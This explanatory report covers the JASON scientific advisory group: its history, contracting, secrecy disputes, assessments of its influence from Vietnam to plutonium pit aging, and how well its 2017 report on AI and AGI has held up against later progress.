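# The JASON advisory group as a model for independent scientific advice on AI

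## What is JASON, and how does it produce its advice?

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors, that has advised the US government on technical questions since 1960, often with access to classified information. The members, who call themselves Jasons, meet each summer in La Jolla, California, to work on questions that government agencies pay them to answer. These have included how plutonium ages inside a warhead, how to run a census, and how large fleets of new satellites will affect astronomy. In January 2017 the group gave the Pentagon a report on artificial intelligence.

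JASON is unusual among the panels that advise the US government because its members choose new members themselves, and the agencies that pay for its work have no vote. That makes it worth studying for anyone who wants governments to get advice on AI from people who know the science and have no commercial interest in the outcome.

### Origins

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957, and the US government went looking for scientific help. Physicists had built radar and the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but most of them had since gone back to their universities. In 1958 three Princeton professors, John Wheeler, Eugene Wigner and Oskar Morgenstern, ran a summer study of military problems called Project 137. Wheeler hoped to create a full-time organization for military research. Few physicists wanted one, as Panofsky (2006), in *The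 Jasons*, recalled. (Wolfgang Panofsky, a particle physicist, had been a Jason since 1965.)

Marvin "Murph" Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner had a more modest idea that worked, a group whose members would keep their university jobs and do national security work on the side. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) reports that around 20 physicists, mostly theorists with their summers free, met in January 1960. The Pentagon had called the effort Project Sunrise. Goldberger's wife, Mildred, disliked that name and suggested Jason, after the hero of the Greek myth. The name is not an acronym, despite the capitals.

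JASON has always relied on a non-profit to handle its administration, including travel, security clearances and money. According to SNAC's archive catalog entry, *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, the Institute for Defense Analyses filled this role from 1959 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International) from 1973 to 1982, and the MITRE Corporation from 1983.

Much of what outsiders know about life inside the group comes from science writer Ann Finkbeiner's 2006 book *The Jasons*. Finkbeiner interviewed 36 Jasons, "roughly half of the membership" according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit that collects JASON reports. Panofsky, in a review, thought the book excellent but noted that it revealed no secrets and that some of its stories stop short because the interviewees wanted them to. The book is therefore a good guide to how Jasons see their work,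 but a weaker one to what the agencies did with the advice.

### From question to report

A study usually starts when an agency has a question. The agency, called the sponsor, commissions the study, pays for it and owns the result. In 2011, Finkbeiner reported, JASON was answering questions from five to ten sponsors and had more requests than it could accept. JASON's members want a question that is specific, answerable and useful, and they will work with the sponsor to find one. They don't advise on policy. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to take over as head, also planned to tell sponsors that the group couldn't usefully do social science, which agencies sometimes wanted to help them understand insurgents and terrorists.

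MITRE then prepares a proposal, and the sponsor orders the study. *JASON facilities requirements* (2021), a government document for companies bidding to run the program, gives May through August as the intense part of the year. The core of this period is a six-week summer session. Members need to know the location early because they book their summer housing in February and March.

For many years the Jasons have met in building 29 on the campus of General Atomics, a defense and energy company. The space requirements include offices for about 40 Jasons, up to three to a room, and at least two 40-seat rooms for secret briefings. A separate suite is for "sensitive compartmented information", the tightly restricted category that covers intelligence sources, and has a 60-seat briefing room and its own computers and printer for writing reports. Everything has to happen in one building. The sponsor's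 experts come and explain the problem, and the Jasons can then read the secret material, argue about it and write their answer without carrying any of it outside. The group's charter, which the government doesn't control, fixes the location, and the government understands that a move would take a vote of the members.

The Jasons mostly reason from equations and basic physics, occasionally run an experiment, and sometimes reach blunt conclusions. FAS's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* lists a 2008 study for intelligence officials on whether high-frequency gravitational waves mattered for national security. The Jasons concluded that the proposed uses were "fundamentally wrong" and that no threat could exist. In 2004, they were asked to recommend changes to Navy sonar signals after a run of whale strandings, but they said they could not because nobody yet understood how the sonar harmed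 the whales. In a 1995 study of privacy on the planned national data network, they found that the technology already existed and that the remaining problems were matters of policy.

MITRE coordinates the final report for each sponsor. A 2020 study illustrates the pace. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy wanted to know how large satellite constellations would affect telescopes, in particular the new Vera Rubin Observatory. The Jasons produced a letter report on September 10 and a full report in November. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences, the other obvious source of independent advice, can take years, by Finkbeiner's account. Very occasionally the Jasons work without a sponsor, as they did that same summer when they studied how universities could safely reopen their laboratories during the COVID-19 pandemic.

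### What the rules are for

A steering committee of Jasons decides who joins, so that sponsors can't control the advice by choosing the advisers. FAS made this point in December 2020 by comparing JASON with the Defense Business Board, another Pentagon panel. The Trump administration had been appointing political allies to that board, but could not do the same with JASON. The Jasons held to their rule in 2002, when they lost their contract with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, over three members it wanted to add.

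Other expert groups are similar but lack this feature. Finkbeiner mentions the Information Science and Technology group, which advises DARPA, and Britain's Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence. Both consist of elite academics and are about as large and as fast as JASON. But their sponsors created them and help to choose the members, who typically leave after a few years. Jasons can stay as long as they like unless the group's own leaders ask them to go. In 2011, Joyce had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median. Sponsors benefit from this experience, since a Jason may have studied the same weapons program several times under different officials.

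Members may choose new members who resemble themselves. In 2011 only 10% of Jasons were women, and half were still physicists. But the group has changed, partly because its customers began asking different questions. It started adding other kinds of scientists, "after some acrimony", after DARPA branched out beyond physics in the early 1970s. It took on biologists in the 1990s, when some of the physicists learned to sequence DNA.

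Security clearances let the Jasons look at work that ordinary reviewers can't. Journals have outside scientists check open research for mistakes, but secret research gets much less of this review because the small, isolated teams doing it can't send it out. The Jasons told Finkbeiner that such research can drift away from reality, and they regard catching it as their niche. All of them held top-secret clearances in 2011, and between half and three-quarters of their studies were classified. Russell Hemley, a chemist and physicist who led the group until 2019, told NPR that no other group combines top academics with clearances to work on any problem.

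Part-time membership is convenient, and it also helps members stay independent. A Jason who tells an agency that its favorite project can't work still has a professorship to return to in the fall. It also brings in people who would never take a government job. In a talk about her book *The Jasons*, Finkbeiner counted 11 Nobel Prize winners among the roughly one hundred people who had ever belonged.

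Six weeks in the summer is a long time for someone with a laboratory and a family, and some Jasons come only four days a week, every other year, or for certain studies. The group calls this its "sticking coefficient" problem. It matters because JASON's method depends on members arguing in person.

### Size and cost

Counts of JASON's membership vary widely. The Nautilus Institute, a think tank, gave 50 members for 2002, and Finkbeiner gave 30 to 40 for 2011. A May 2026 government notice, copied by the contract database HigherGov in *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gives about 70. The counts probably differ partly in whom they include, since older Jasons can stay on as senior advisers. If Finkbeiner's 36 interviewees were half the membership, the total was already around 70 in 2006.

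The fees are large by academic standards and small by those of industry. Jasons earned $850 a day in 2004, and Finkbeiner thought they could make ten times as much as industry consultants. If 50 members had each worked all 30 weekdays of a six-week summer at that rate, the bill would have been

50 × 30 × $850 = $1.275 million.

This is an upper bound on summer fees, since many members come for only part of the time. The Nautilus Institute put the group's 2002 budget at $3.75 million, with $1.5 million from the Department of Defense and $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies. The scientists' summer pay was therefore at most about a third of the total. The rest presumably went to the building, travel, security, staff and similar expenses.

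JASON now costs more, at roughly $10 million a year for studies and support together, based on the $52.3 million in orders that HigherGov lists under the contract that began in February 2021. That is still very little compared with what the government spends on warheads and satellites.

### The umbrella contract

All of this runs through a single umbrella contract between MITRE and the Pentagon, formally an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract. An official explained how it works to Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for FAS and reported the explanation in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019). The umbrella contract sets the terms but doesn't itself buy any studies. Any agency that wants a study places a "task order" on it, which is in effect a small contract of its own. The Census Bureau can therefore hire JASON without starting a procurement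 from scratch.

The weakness of this arrangement is that if the Pentagon declines to renew the umbrella contract, every other agency loses its usual way of ordering a study. This happened in the spring of 2019, when the Pentagon offered to pay for only one study. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, kept the group going with an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies of its own, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). That is about $1.7 million per study, including management.

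The Pentagon went back to an umbrella contract in 2021. MITRE was the only bidder, and the contract had a maximum value of just under $47 million, according to the award notice in Defense Daily. Orders outgrew this, and in March 2026 the department raised the ceiling, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). The period for placing new orders was due to end on August 27, 2026. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to run the program next, and said it planned to consider only federally funded research centers and university-affiliated ones, because it needed unbiased research. It is unclear from public records whether the Pentagon has signed a new contract. Some work may have continued anyway, since HigherGov lists a one-year order from March 2026, worth up to $7 million, for managing the program.

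### Secrecy and the sponsor's report

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many of the committees that advise US agencies to have a balanced membership and to meet in public. JASON, by contrast, chooses its own members, doesn't publicize their names and meets behind closed doors. It isn't clear whether the Act formally exempts the group. The closest thing to an official position is in USDA (2019), where Department of Agriculture officials described JASON as private individuals under contract to give advice. That suggests that agencies see JASON as a contractor rather than an advisory committee. But the officials were applying the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and didn't address whether JASON is exempt from the Advisory Committee Act.

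USDA withheld all 133 pages of *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*, an unclassified 2016 JASON report that Aftergood had requested. Its letter argued that advice an agency requests from outside consultants can count as part of the agency's internal discussions, which the law protects so that people will speak frankly.

This argument has some merit. Finkbeiner's sources among the sponsors described a hypothetical agency head who wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own advisory board politely recommends further research, but the head suspects the board of being kind and asks JASON for the real answer. Fewer officials would do that if, instead of belonging to them, the answer went straight to the newspapers and to their critics in Congress.

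It also makes the answer easy to withhold. A report about measuring crops is far less sensitive than one about nuclear weapons, and the USDA officials named no pending decision that its release would have disturbed. The report eventually became public and was on FAS's list by February 2022. In May 2019 FAS reported that DARPA had refused, on appeal, to release another unclassified 2016 study, "Counterspace". The agency called the study deliberative and said it contained information covered by arms export rules. It was still missing from the list in 2022. A 2018 report on satellite performance for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, was originally unclassified, but the government classified it after someone asked for a copy.

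Agencies can also take years to deny a request. Aftergood filed one with the Pentagon in January 2015. Six years later, the Department of Defense (2021) gave its final answer, withholding all 528 pages as military or space technical data. The Pentagon's own JASON program manager made the decision.

The refusal that looks worst for the sponsor came in 2009, after the Jasons told the Pentagon that important parts of its basic research were "broken" and that more money would not fix them. According to FAS (2009), the office that had received the report released a few paragraphs and withheld the rest, including those findings, as opinions still under evaluation. Congress also had the report, and within months it printed the findings in the papers accompanying the annual defense bill.

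## How independent has JASON been, and what difference has its advice made?

Admirers credit JASON with stopping bad weapons projects, and even with keeping nuclear weapons out of the Vietnam War. These claims are hard to check because many of the reports are secret, officials rarely explain what changed their minds, and much of the testimony comes from JASON's own members. The evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others.

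### A barrier across the Ho Chi Minh Trail

By early 1966 the US had been bombing North Vietnam for about a year, and some Jasons doubted that it was achieving anything. According to Seymour Deitchman's *An Insider's Account*, they asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, through former presidential science adviser George Kistiakowsky, whether he would welcome a study, and he agreed. (Deitchman, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, worked with the Jasons that summer.) The study would examine whether the bombing was working and whether the US could instead block the flow of men and supplies into South Vietnam.

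Deitchman and five Jasons sketched the barrier in one afternoon. The military would scatter sensors along the jungle trails through Laos, listen for trucks and footsteps, and send aircraft to attack whatever the sensors picked up. The Jasons gave the scheme about a one in twenty chance of success. McNamara, frustrated with the bombing, went ahead anyway.

There is good evidence that JASON caused this decision. Deitchman was in the room when McNamara took out the report, with pages marked, and asked about little except the barrier. It is less clear that the barrier did much good. Deitchman thought the sensors did a lot to end the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in 1968, but he had helped design the system, and North Vietnam kept supplying its forces until it won the war.

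The bombing study was less well received. The Jasons reported that the figures on enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether the US strategy was winning. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior aides, concluded from this that the study had failed. The Nautilus Institute says the bombing and barrier studies had a major impact on McNamara's view that the US couldn't win. That may be right, but he was already tired of the bombing's poor results when he met the Jasons, and nobody recorded how much their report contributed to his view.

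Freeman Dyson, a physicist and longtime Jason, denied that the barrier was JASON's work. In the 1998 Web of Stories interview *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, he attributed it to "JASON East", a separate and more senior group in Massachusetts that had borrowed JASON's name and administrators. Some of the planning did happen in Massachusetts, but Deitchman placed most of the work at JASON's own summer session in Santa Barbara and named the Jasons Fred Zachariasen, George Zweig and Henry Kendall among the barrier's inventors. Deitchman worked on the barrier himself and his account is more detailed than Dyson's, so it seems fair to give JASON a large share of the responsibility.

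Freeman Dyson recalled that JASON members were physically harassed during the Vietnam War, especially at Columbia University, and named Sidney Drell and Murray Gell-Mann among those who suffered. Someone burned down the garage of another member, Gordon MacDonald. Several members resigned. One of them, Edwin Salpeter, objected less to the electronic barrier JASON had proposed than to any association with the government at that time. Dyson took the opposite view. Working for Britain's Bomber Command in the Second World War had taught him that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it.

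### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

Dyson's own work on the war began after he heard General Maxwell Taylor, an adviser to President Johnson, say at a cocktail party that it might be fun to drop a nuclear weapon once in a while to see what the other side would do. Four alarmed Jasons decided to work out what would actually happen. Their study, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues' *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), took three months of labor in total. It considered only "tactical" use, meaning strikes on military targets in the combat zone that avoided civilians as far as practicable.

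JASON's "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" found very few targets worth hitting. In war games, each nuclear strike had killed or wounded about 100 soldiers, but those soldiers were massed for battle, whereas the Viet Cong moved in small groups under trees and were hard to find. In one exercise, a fast observation plane spotted none of its targets in eight flights, while a slower one found 31% of 72. Bridges and airfields were better targets, but one nuclear weapon could replace only about 12 ordinary attack flights, so replacing the whole bombing campaign would have required about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

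Another option was to block the mountain trails by knocking down the forest. The trouble, as the authors put it, is that "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. A force of 50,000 could then clear

50,000 × 10 feet = 500,000 feet,

or about 95 miles, every day. Even several hundred large weapons would therefore close the routes for weeks or months, and the war looked likely to last longer than that.

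The Americans, by contrast, were easy to hit. Their forces were packed into 14 bases containing about 70 target areas. If the Soviet Union supplied the weapons, guerrillas could bring them in by truck or small boat. One bomb at each of three bases might kill 5,000 Americans, as many as were then dying in a year of the war. About 100 bombs, used together, would essentially end the US ability to fight in Vietnam. "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage if only the US used them, and would be a disaster if both sides did.

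Deitchman believed the study changed minds. Before it, he had often heard officers talk about "a few nukes." When he returned to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966, after the Jasons had briefed their results, he heard no such talk. MacDonald, an executive at the Institute for Defense Analyses at the time, later said that the report had a major effect on Johnson and McNamara.

JASON's nuclear study gave opponents of nuclear use a good argument, but the evidence that it prevented anything is weak, more so than the group's admirers usually admit. Deitchman couldn't remember anyone discussing the study with McNamara. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research director, did not recall a briefing on it, and Hal Lewis, who chaired JASON that year, called it no big deal. The study also didn't permanently end talk of using nuclear weapons. In February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked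 for planning on nuclear options at Khe Sanh, and a column in The Washington Post, *A-Weapons Must Be Limited If Used in South Vietnam* (1968), described "insistent rumors" that Johnson was considering them. It isn't clear that there was a serious plan to stop, and Levi wrote in *JASON’s Tactical Lessons* that nobody knows how seriously officials considered the idea. Dyson said he didn't know whether the report had any effect.

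### What Weinberg admitted

Steven Weinberg, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, was one of the report's four authors. After the Pentagon declassified it, he explained in *What is JASON?* that he had opposed using nuclear weapons from the start, partly on ethical grounds. The authors left out ethical arguments because these would have cast doubt on their impartiality, and because readers would trust their own moral judgment anyway. Weinberg called the analysis honest, but he admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning", and that he wouldn't have helped write the report if he had expected different ones.

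This doesn't make the conclusions wrong. The arithmetic about trees and bases doesn't depend on who does it, and the authors set out their assumptions, labeled their guesses and asked professional experts to check the work. They also explained that war games at RAND, a military research organization, had made nuclear weapons look more useful because the games lasted only a few days and forced large armies into the open.

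Weinberg's values decided whether he would help with the study at all, which undermines the idea that JASON's advice is neutral because the authors leave values out. If the rumor that prompted the study had reached four physicists who expected nuclear weapons to work well, they might have written a different report or none. An official reading the report in 1967 had no way to know this, and secrecy kept outside critics from checking it. The authors also said that they wanted to avoid political and moral judgments, but then concluded that the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad". A short statement of the authors' views and a review by someone who disagreed with them would have made the report more trustworthy with little extra work.

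The study also depended on JASON's freedom to choose its own topics, which it has mostly lost. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency set aside money for the group each year, and the Jasons decided what to study with it. Deitchman never knew the Pentagon to reject a topic. Sponsors now order studies one at a time, so a few worried members would find it much harder to spend a summer on a question that no agency wanted to ask.

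### Weapons in space, small nuclear tests and Havana syndrome

JASON's reviews of weapons programs are easier to assess, because someone usually had to decide whether to continue funding the program. In 1989 the Jasons reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small interceptors into orbit to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. They and other reviewers found no fundamental flaw but many unsolved problems. The Pentagon made the interceptors central to its missile defense plans, and the Clinton administration dropped them in 1993. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and a new president had taken office, so there is little reason to credit or blame JASON for the decision.

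The hafnium bomb is a better example. Its promoters wanted to pack the power of a small atomic bomb into something the size of a hand grenade. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms control official, paid JASON $20,000 to review the idea, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group POGO. The Jasons found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the program. Zimmerman estimated that this saved at least tens of millions of dollars. His account may be biased, though, because he had commissioned the review and gave the account in a letter to a newspaper while JASON was fighting for its funding.

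In 1995 the US was deciding what kind of nuclear test ban to accept. Some officials wanted the treaty to allow explosions of up to 500 tons of TNT, about a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Modern warheads use a little fusion fuel to boost the explosion, and JASON found that tests too small to reach this stage would have limited value. Its members were also confident in the existing weapons. On August 11, within days of their findings, President Clinton announced that the US would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions. He signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

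This is probably JASON's best claim to have influenced a major decision. The study answered the question Clinton faced, and he reached the same conclusion shortly afterward. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) repeats a claim from Finkbeiner's book that the group had a major role in the push for the treaty. But Clinton also had assurances from the energy secretary and the heads of the weapons laboratories, and he would have struggled to proceed without them.

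The studies of "Havana syndrome" tested the group's independence in a different way, because many officials already believed there had been an attack. From late 2016, US diplomats in Cuba reported headaches, dizziness and other symptoms, often along with strange sounds. In 2018 the Jasons told the State Department that the recorded sounds most likely came from crickets, not a microwave weapon. In 2021 they looked at a wider set of cases and found no compelling evidence that anyone had used radio waves or another form of directed energy. These findings don't prove that no attack took place or that the patients weren't ill.

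In 2020, by contrast, a National Academies panel had judged pulsed radio energy the most plausible explanation for some of the cases. In March 2023 most US intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible, which was closer to JASON's view. But they had run their own long investigation, and there is no public evidence of how much they relied on the Jasons. The public learned of both JASON studies through the press. FAS credits BuzzFeed for its copy of the first and *The New York Times* for its copy of the second.

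### Losing the contract twice

JASON's independence has twice harmed it, or at least come close to doing so. In March 2002 DARPA, then its main sponsor, ended their 42-year relationship because the Jasons wouldn't accept its three candidates for membership. The refusal is the best evidence that JASON is serious about choosing its own members, because the group had not yet found a replacement for DARPA. It survived because someone higher up still wanted its advice, and in June it signed a new contract with the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, which oversees DARPA.

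In 2019 the same part of the Pentagon stopped sponsoring JASON. It had invited bids for a new five-year contract and was due to announce a winner in mid-March, but on March 28, three days before the old contract expired, it canceled the competition. An official who explained the process to Aftergood didn't know why the competition was canceled.

The Pentagon's public statements did little to clarify its decision. In Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019), a spokesperson said the department had "not terminated" its contract with MITRE, which was true only in the sense that the contract had run out. The department also said that ending the arrangement made "economic sense" and, according to *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, an NPR story carried by WJCT, that it no longer needed the group's advice. The savings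 were tiny, since JASON cost about $7 million a year, or one dollar in every 100,000 of the Pentagon's $700 billion budget.

The Federation of American Scientists later named Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, as the official who had refused to renew JASON's contract, but nobody has established his motive. Critics suspected that the Trump administration disliked outside scrutiny, and the Navy had just abolished its own research advisory committee after 73 years. Russell Hemley, who led JASON, declined to blame politics, though he had a reason to avoid criticizing the administration because JASON needed to win back its contract.

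The National Nuclear Security Administration stepped in on April 25, when JASON had only days of funding left. On May 3, members of both parties in the House and Senate asked the Pentagon to find the group a permanent home. Congress later directed the department to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". The Pentagon still requested no money for it in the next budget, so the House added $3 million for overhead. The Pentagon eventually held a new competition, and MITRE kept the work.

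Both times, JASON kept its rules and needed outside help to survive. Its members can decide who joins, but they can't make an agency pay for advice. They have relied on other agencies and members of Congress who had found the group useful and were willing to protest on its behalf.

### Still at work

JASON has continued to produce reports under the new contract. The National Science Foundation commissioned several on how to protect university research from foreign governments without closing it off. It ordered the most recent, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), to meet requirements Congress had written into law. In June 2024, its leaders, including Scott Kemp and Tom Prince, presented the report to university research administrators (slides in *JASON Report*, 2024).

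JASON's latest dated public report, *Plutonium Aging* (March 25, 2026), concerns pits, the plutonium cores that set off nuclear weapons. Congress asked for the study because the National Nuclear Security Administration wants to make at least 80 new pits a year, partly on the grounds that the old ones are aging. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports a working cost estimate of $25 billion for just one of the two pit factories.

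JASON had advised on pits before, and both supporters and critics of the nuclear weapons agency have quoted that advice. In 2006 the Jasons found that most types of pit should last at least 100 years. In November 2019 they wrote a short letter urging the government to restart production "as expeditiously as possible", and the director of the Los Alamos laboratory cited it to justify the program. The Jasons also warned in the letter that they hadn't had time for a full study, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) points out. When they wrote it, JASON depended on the agency to keep operating. There is no evidence that this influenced them, but it is an awkward position for an independent adviser.

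The 2026 findings were less convenient for the agency. The Jasons concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far don't raise doubts about the weapons' present performance. They still recommended building the capacity to make pits, in case problems appear later.

When the Union of Concerned Scientists requested the unclassified summary, NNSA blacked out every finding and recommendation. The group published the redacted pages on July 15 in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) and asked whether the agency was suppressing science that hurt its case. The agency released the text on August 7 but is still withholding the full report.

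It is too early to say whether the study will change the program. Slow aging weakens one argument for new pits, but the agency also wants them for new warhead designs, and a 2019 law requires it to be able to make 80 a year. *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging*, a section of federal law, requires the agency to seek another JASON assessment by 2030.

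## What did JASON tell the Pentagon about AI in 2017, and how has it held up?

In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office wanted to know how close scientists were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can perform any task a human might do. JASON answered in January 2017 with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The Jasons thought that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had revolutionized AI but was hard to make reliable, and that AGI was a small, slow field that deserved little of the Pentagon's money. They were right about reliability but mostly wrong about AGI, although their description of the field in 2016 was fair.

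### The questions and the briefings

The officials who commissioned the study were hopeful about AGI. Robots already did well in narrow, structured settings, they wrote, but coped badly with the open world, and fixing this would take a science of general intelligence. They asked four questions:

1. Had researchers made the breakthroughs needed for a general ability to acquire knowledge? Generally not, the Jasons replied. Progress was enormous, but it came one domain at a time.
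2. Could researchers build elements of general reasoning, planning and problem solving for large, uncertain domains? Deep learning worked in some of these, notably city driving, but not because it had produced elements of general intelligence.
3. Did scientists understand social cognition well enough to build machines that users would trust, or machines that could represent their users' goals and plans? The Jasons said no to the first and saw "considerable potential" in the second.
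4. Could engineers verify that AI systems would do what people wanted? The methods for this were immature.

David Han, an official in the sponsor's office, arranged for seventeen people to brief the Jasons over three days in June and July 2016. Nine came from universities, seven from government, and one, Peter Norvig of Google, from industry. Nobody came from DeepMind or OpenAI, which were openly trying to build AGI with deep learning.

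All of them were unclassified, and the Jasons heard nothing about the Pentagon's own development programs, so JASON's security clearances, usually one of its main advantages, didn't help.

### Pandas, gibbons and the "ilities"

The most useful part of the study concerns what the Jasons called the "ilities": reliability, maintainability, verifiability and similar qualities that engineers want before they trust a machine. Deep learning was weak on these, and the Jasons suspected that the weakness was inherent to the method.

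The Jasons started from computer scientist Mary Shaw's 1990 account of how an engineering discipline develops. At first, virtuosos and talented amateurs practice a craft. Then companies start selling the product, and skilled workers follow procedures that experience has shown to work. Finally, the procedures gain a scientific basis, which trained professionals use to predict what a design will do. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had gone through all three stages. The Jasons placed deep learning early in the second stage.

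They doubted that it would mature the way compilers had. Programmers can check the code that runs a neural network like any other code. The trouble is with the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the right answer and nudges each weight *w* in the direction that reduces the error *E*:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

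Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is how quickly the error changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The result is millions or billions of weights that no person chose. They depend on the training examples, and even on the order in which the examples came. Two networks trained for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree about rare cases. Engineers can't tell from the weights what a network will do, and they can't try every input either. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains

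1,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 3,000,000

numbers, so it is a single point in a space with three million dimensions.

To show what can go wrong, the Jasons borrowed an experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then used the same sort of calculus as in training, but kept the weights fixed and worked out how to change the picture. This gave them a pattern that looks like colored static, which they added to the photograph very faintly:

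new picture = panda + 0.007 × pattern

To a person, the new picture shows the same panda. The network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and his colleagues explained this by pointing out that tiny changes add up. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network's score for "gibbon" is just a weighted sum of the input numbers. Random static would raise some terms and lower others, and most of the effect would cancel out. The pattern raises all of them. If each of three million inputs changes by 0.007, the score goes up by

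0.007 × 3,000,000 = 21,000

times the size of an average weight.

The Jasons concluded more broadly that a space with so many dimensions will always contain pockets of wrong answers. Such errors are tolerable in a photo app but probably not in a weapon. They suggested building networks into larger systems whose other parts supervise them. They also wanted the Pentagon to test AI well outside expected conditions, since some errors are far worse than others and it's hard to foresee all the bad ones.

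### What JASON recommended

The Jasons made six recommendations. The Pentagon should:

1. follow and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, with staff who understood them;
2. help turn AI into an engineering discipline, with a focus on the "ilities";
3. keep its AGI research modest and put more into AI that helps people do their jobs;
4. save and label its own mission data for research;
5. give its researchers shared datasets and computing power;
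6. look for uses of AI in small embedded devices, and consider special chips for them.

The Federation of American Scientists, which broke the news of the study, stressed how hard it would be for the Pentagon to validate AI systems. Other coverage was less careful. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, presented a statement about the current state of research as a prediction about the future. One AI specialist told the magazine that AGI was "not even possible", which goes well beyond anything the Jasons wrote. A Pentagon spokesperson said that officials read and carefully consider all JASON reports, but didn't say what they would do about this one.

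### The warnings that held up

The "ilities" are still a problem, despite nearly nine years of rapid progress. In October 2025 the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* described "significant challenges" in extending safety engineering to systems that include machine learning. The National Academies committee wasn't entirely independent of JASON, since one of its members, Thomas Dietterich, had briefed the Jasons in 2016.

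The Jasons were also right that only large organizations with a lot of data and computing power would be able to do research at the cutting edge. This was less obvious in 2016 than it sounds now. The networks they described took at most two weeks to train on 8 to 16 graphics chips, which many universities could afford. But the Jasons understood that better results required larger networks, more data and faster hardware all at once. Doubling both the network and the data would take

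2 × 2 = 4

times as much computation. Private companies now build most frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and they also control much of the evidence about them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, recently studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

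JASON found that most AI models need periodic retraining and that the Pentagon's purchasing rules must allow for it. This was sound but not very daring, since a system that recognizes targets has to be updated to recognize new ones.

JASON contradicted itself on self-driving vehicles. In the summary, the Jasons wrote that policy was holding the vehicles back more than technology was. In a later chapter, they expected "at least a decade of challenging work" on military ground vehicles and noted that self-driving civilian cars were only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions. Military trucks face harder demands than taxis, which explains some of the difference, but most of the difficulties the Jasons listed, such as snow, missing lane markings, careless children and windblown garbage cans, apply to civilian cars too. The later chapter was closer to the truth. Waymo didn't open a driverless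 taxi service to the general public until 2020, and it started in Phoenix, where the rules were already permissive.

### A revolution in AGI after all

The Jasons wrote that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI. That was fair, because the systems of 2016 were specialized, and the program that beat the world's best Go players couldn't do much else. They also forecast that the technologies behind the AI boom "may impact AGI only modestly". That forecast was wrong, because the general-purpose systems of 2026 are deep neural networks.

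METR tracks how fast these systems are improving by their "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In METR's original tests, the time horizon doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with new tests of public models. The update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

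AI time horizons are less precise than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

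A bigger caveat is that real work is messier than tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

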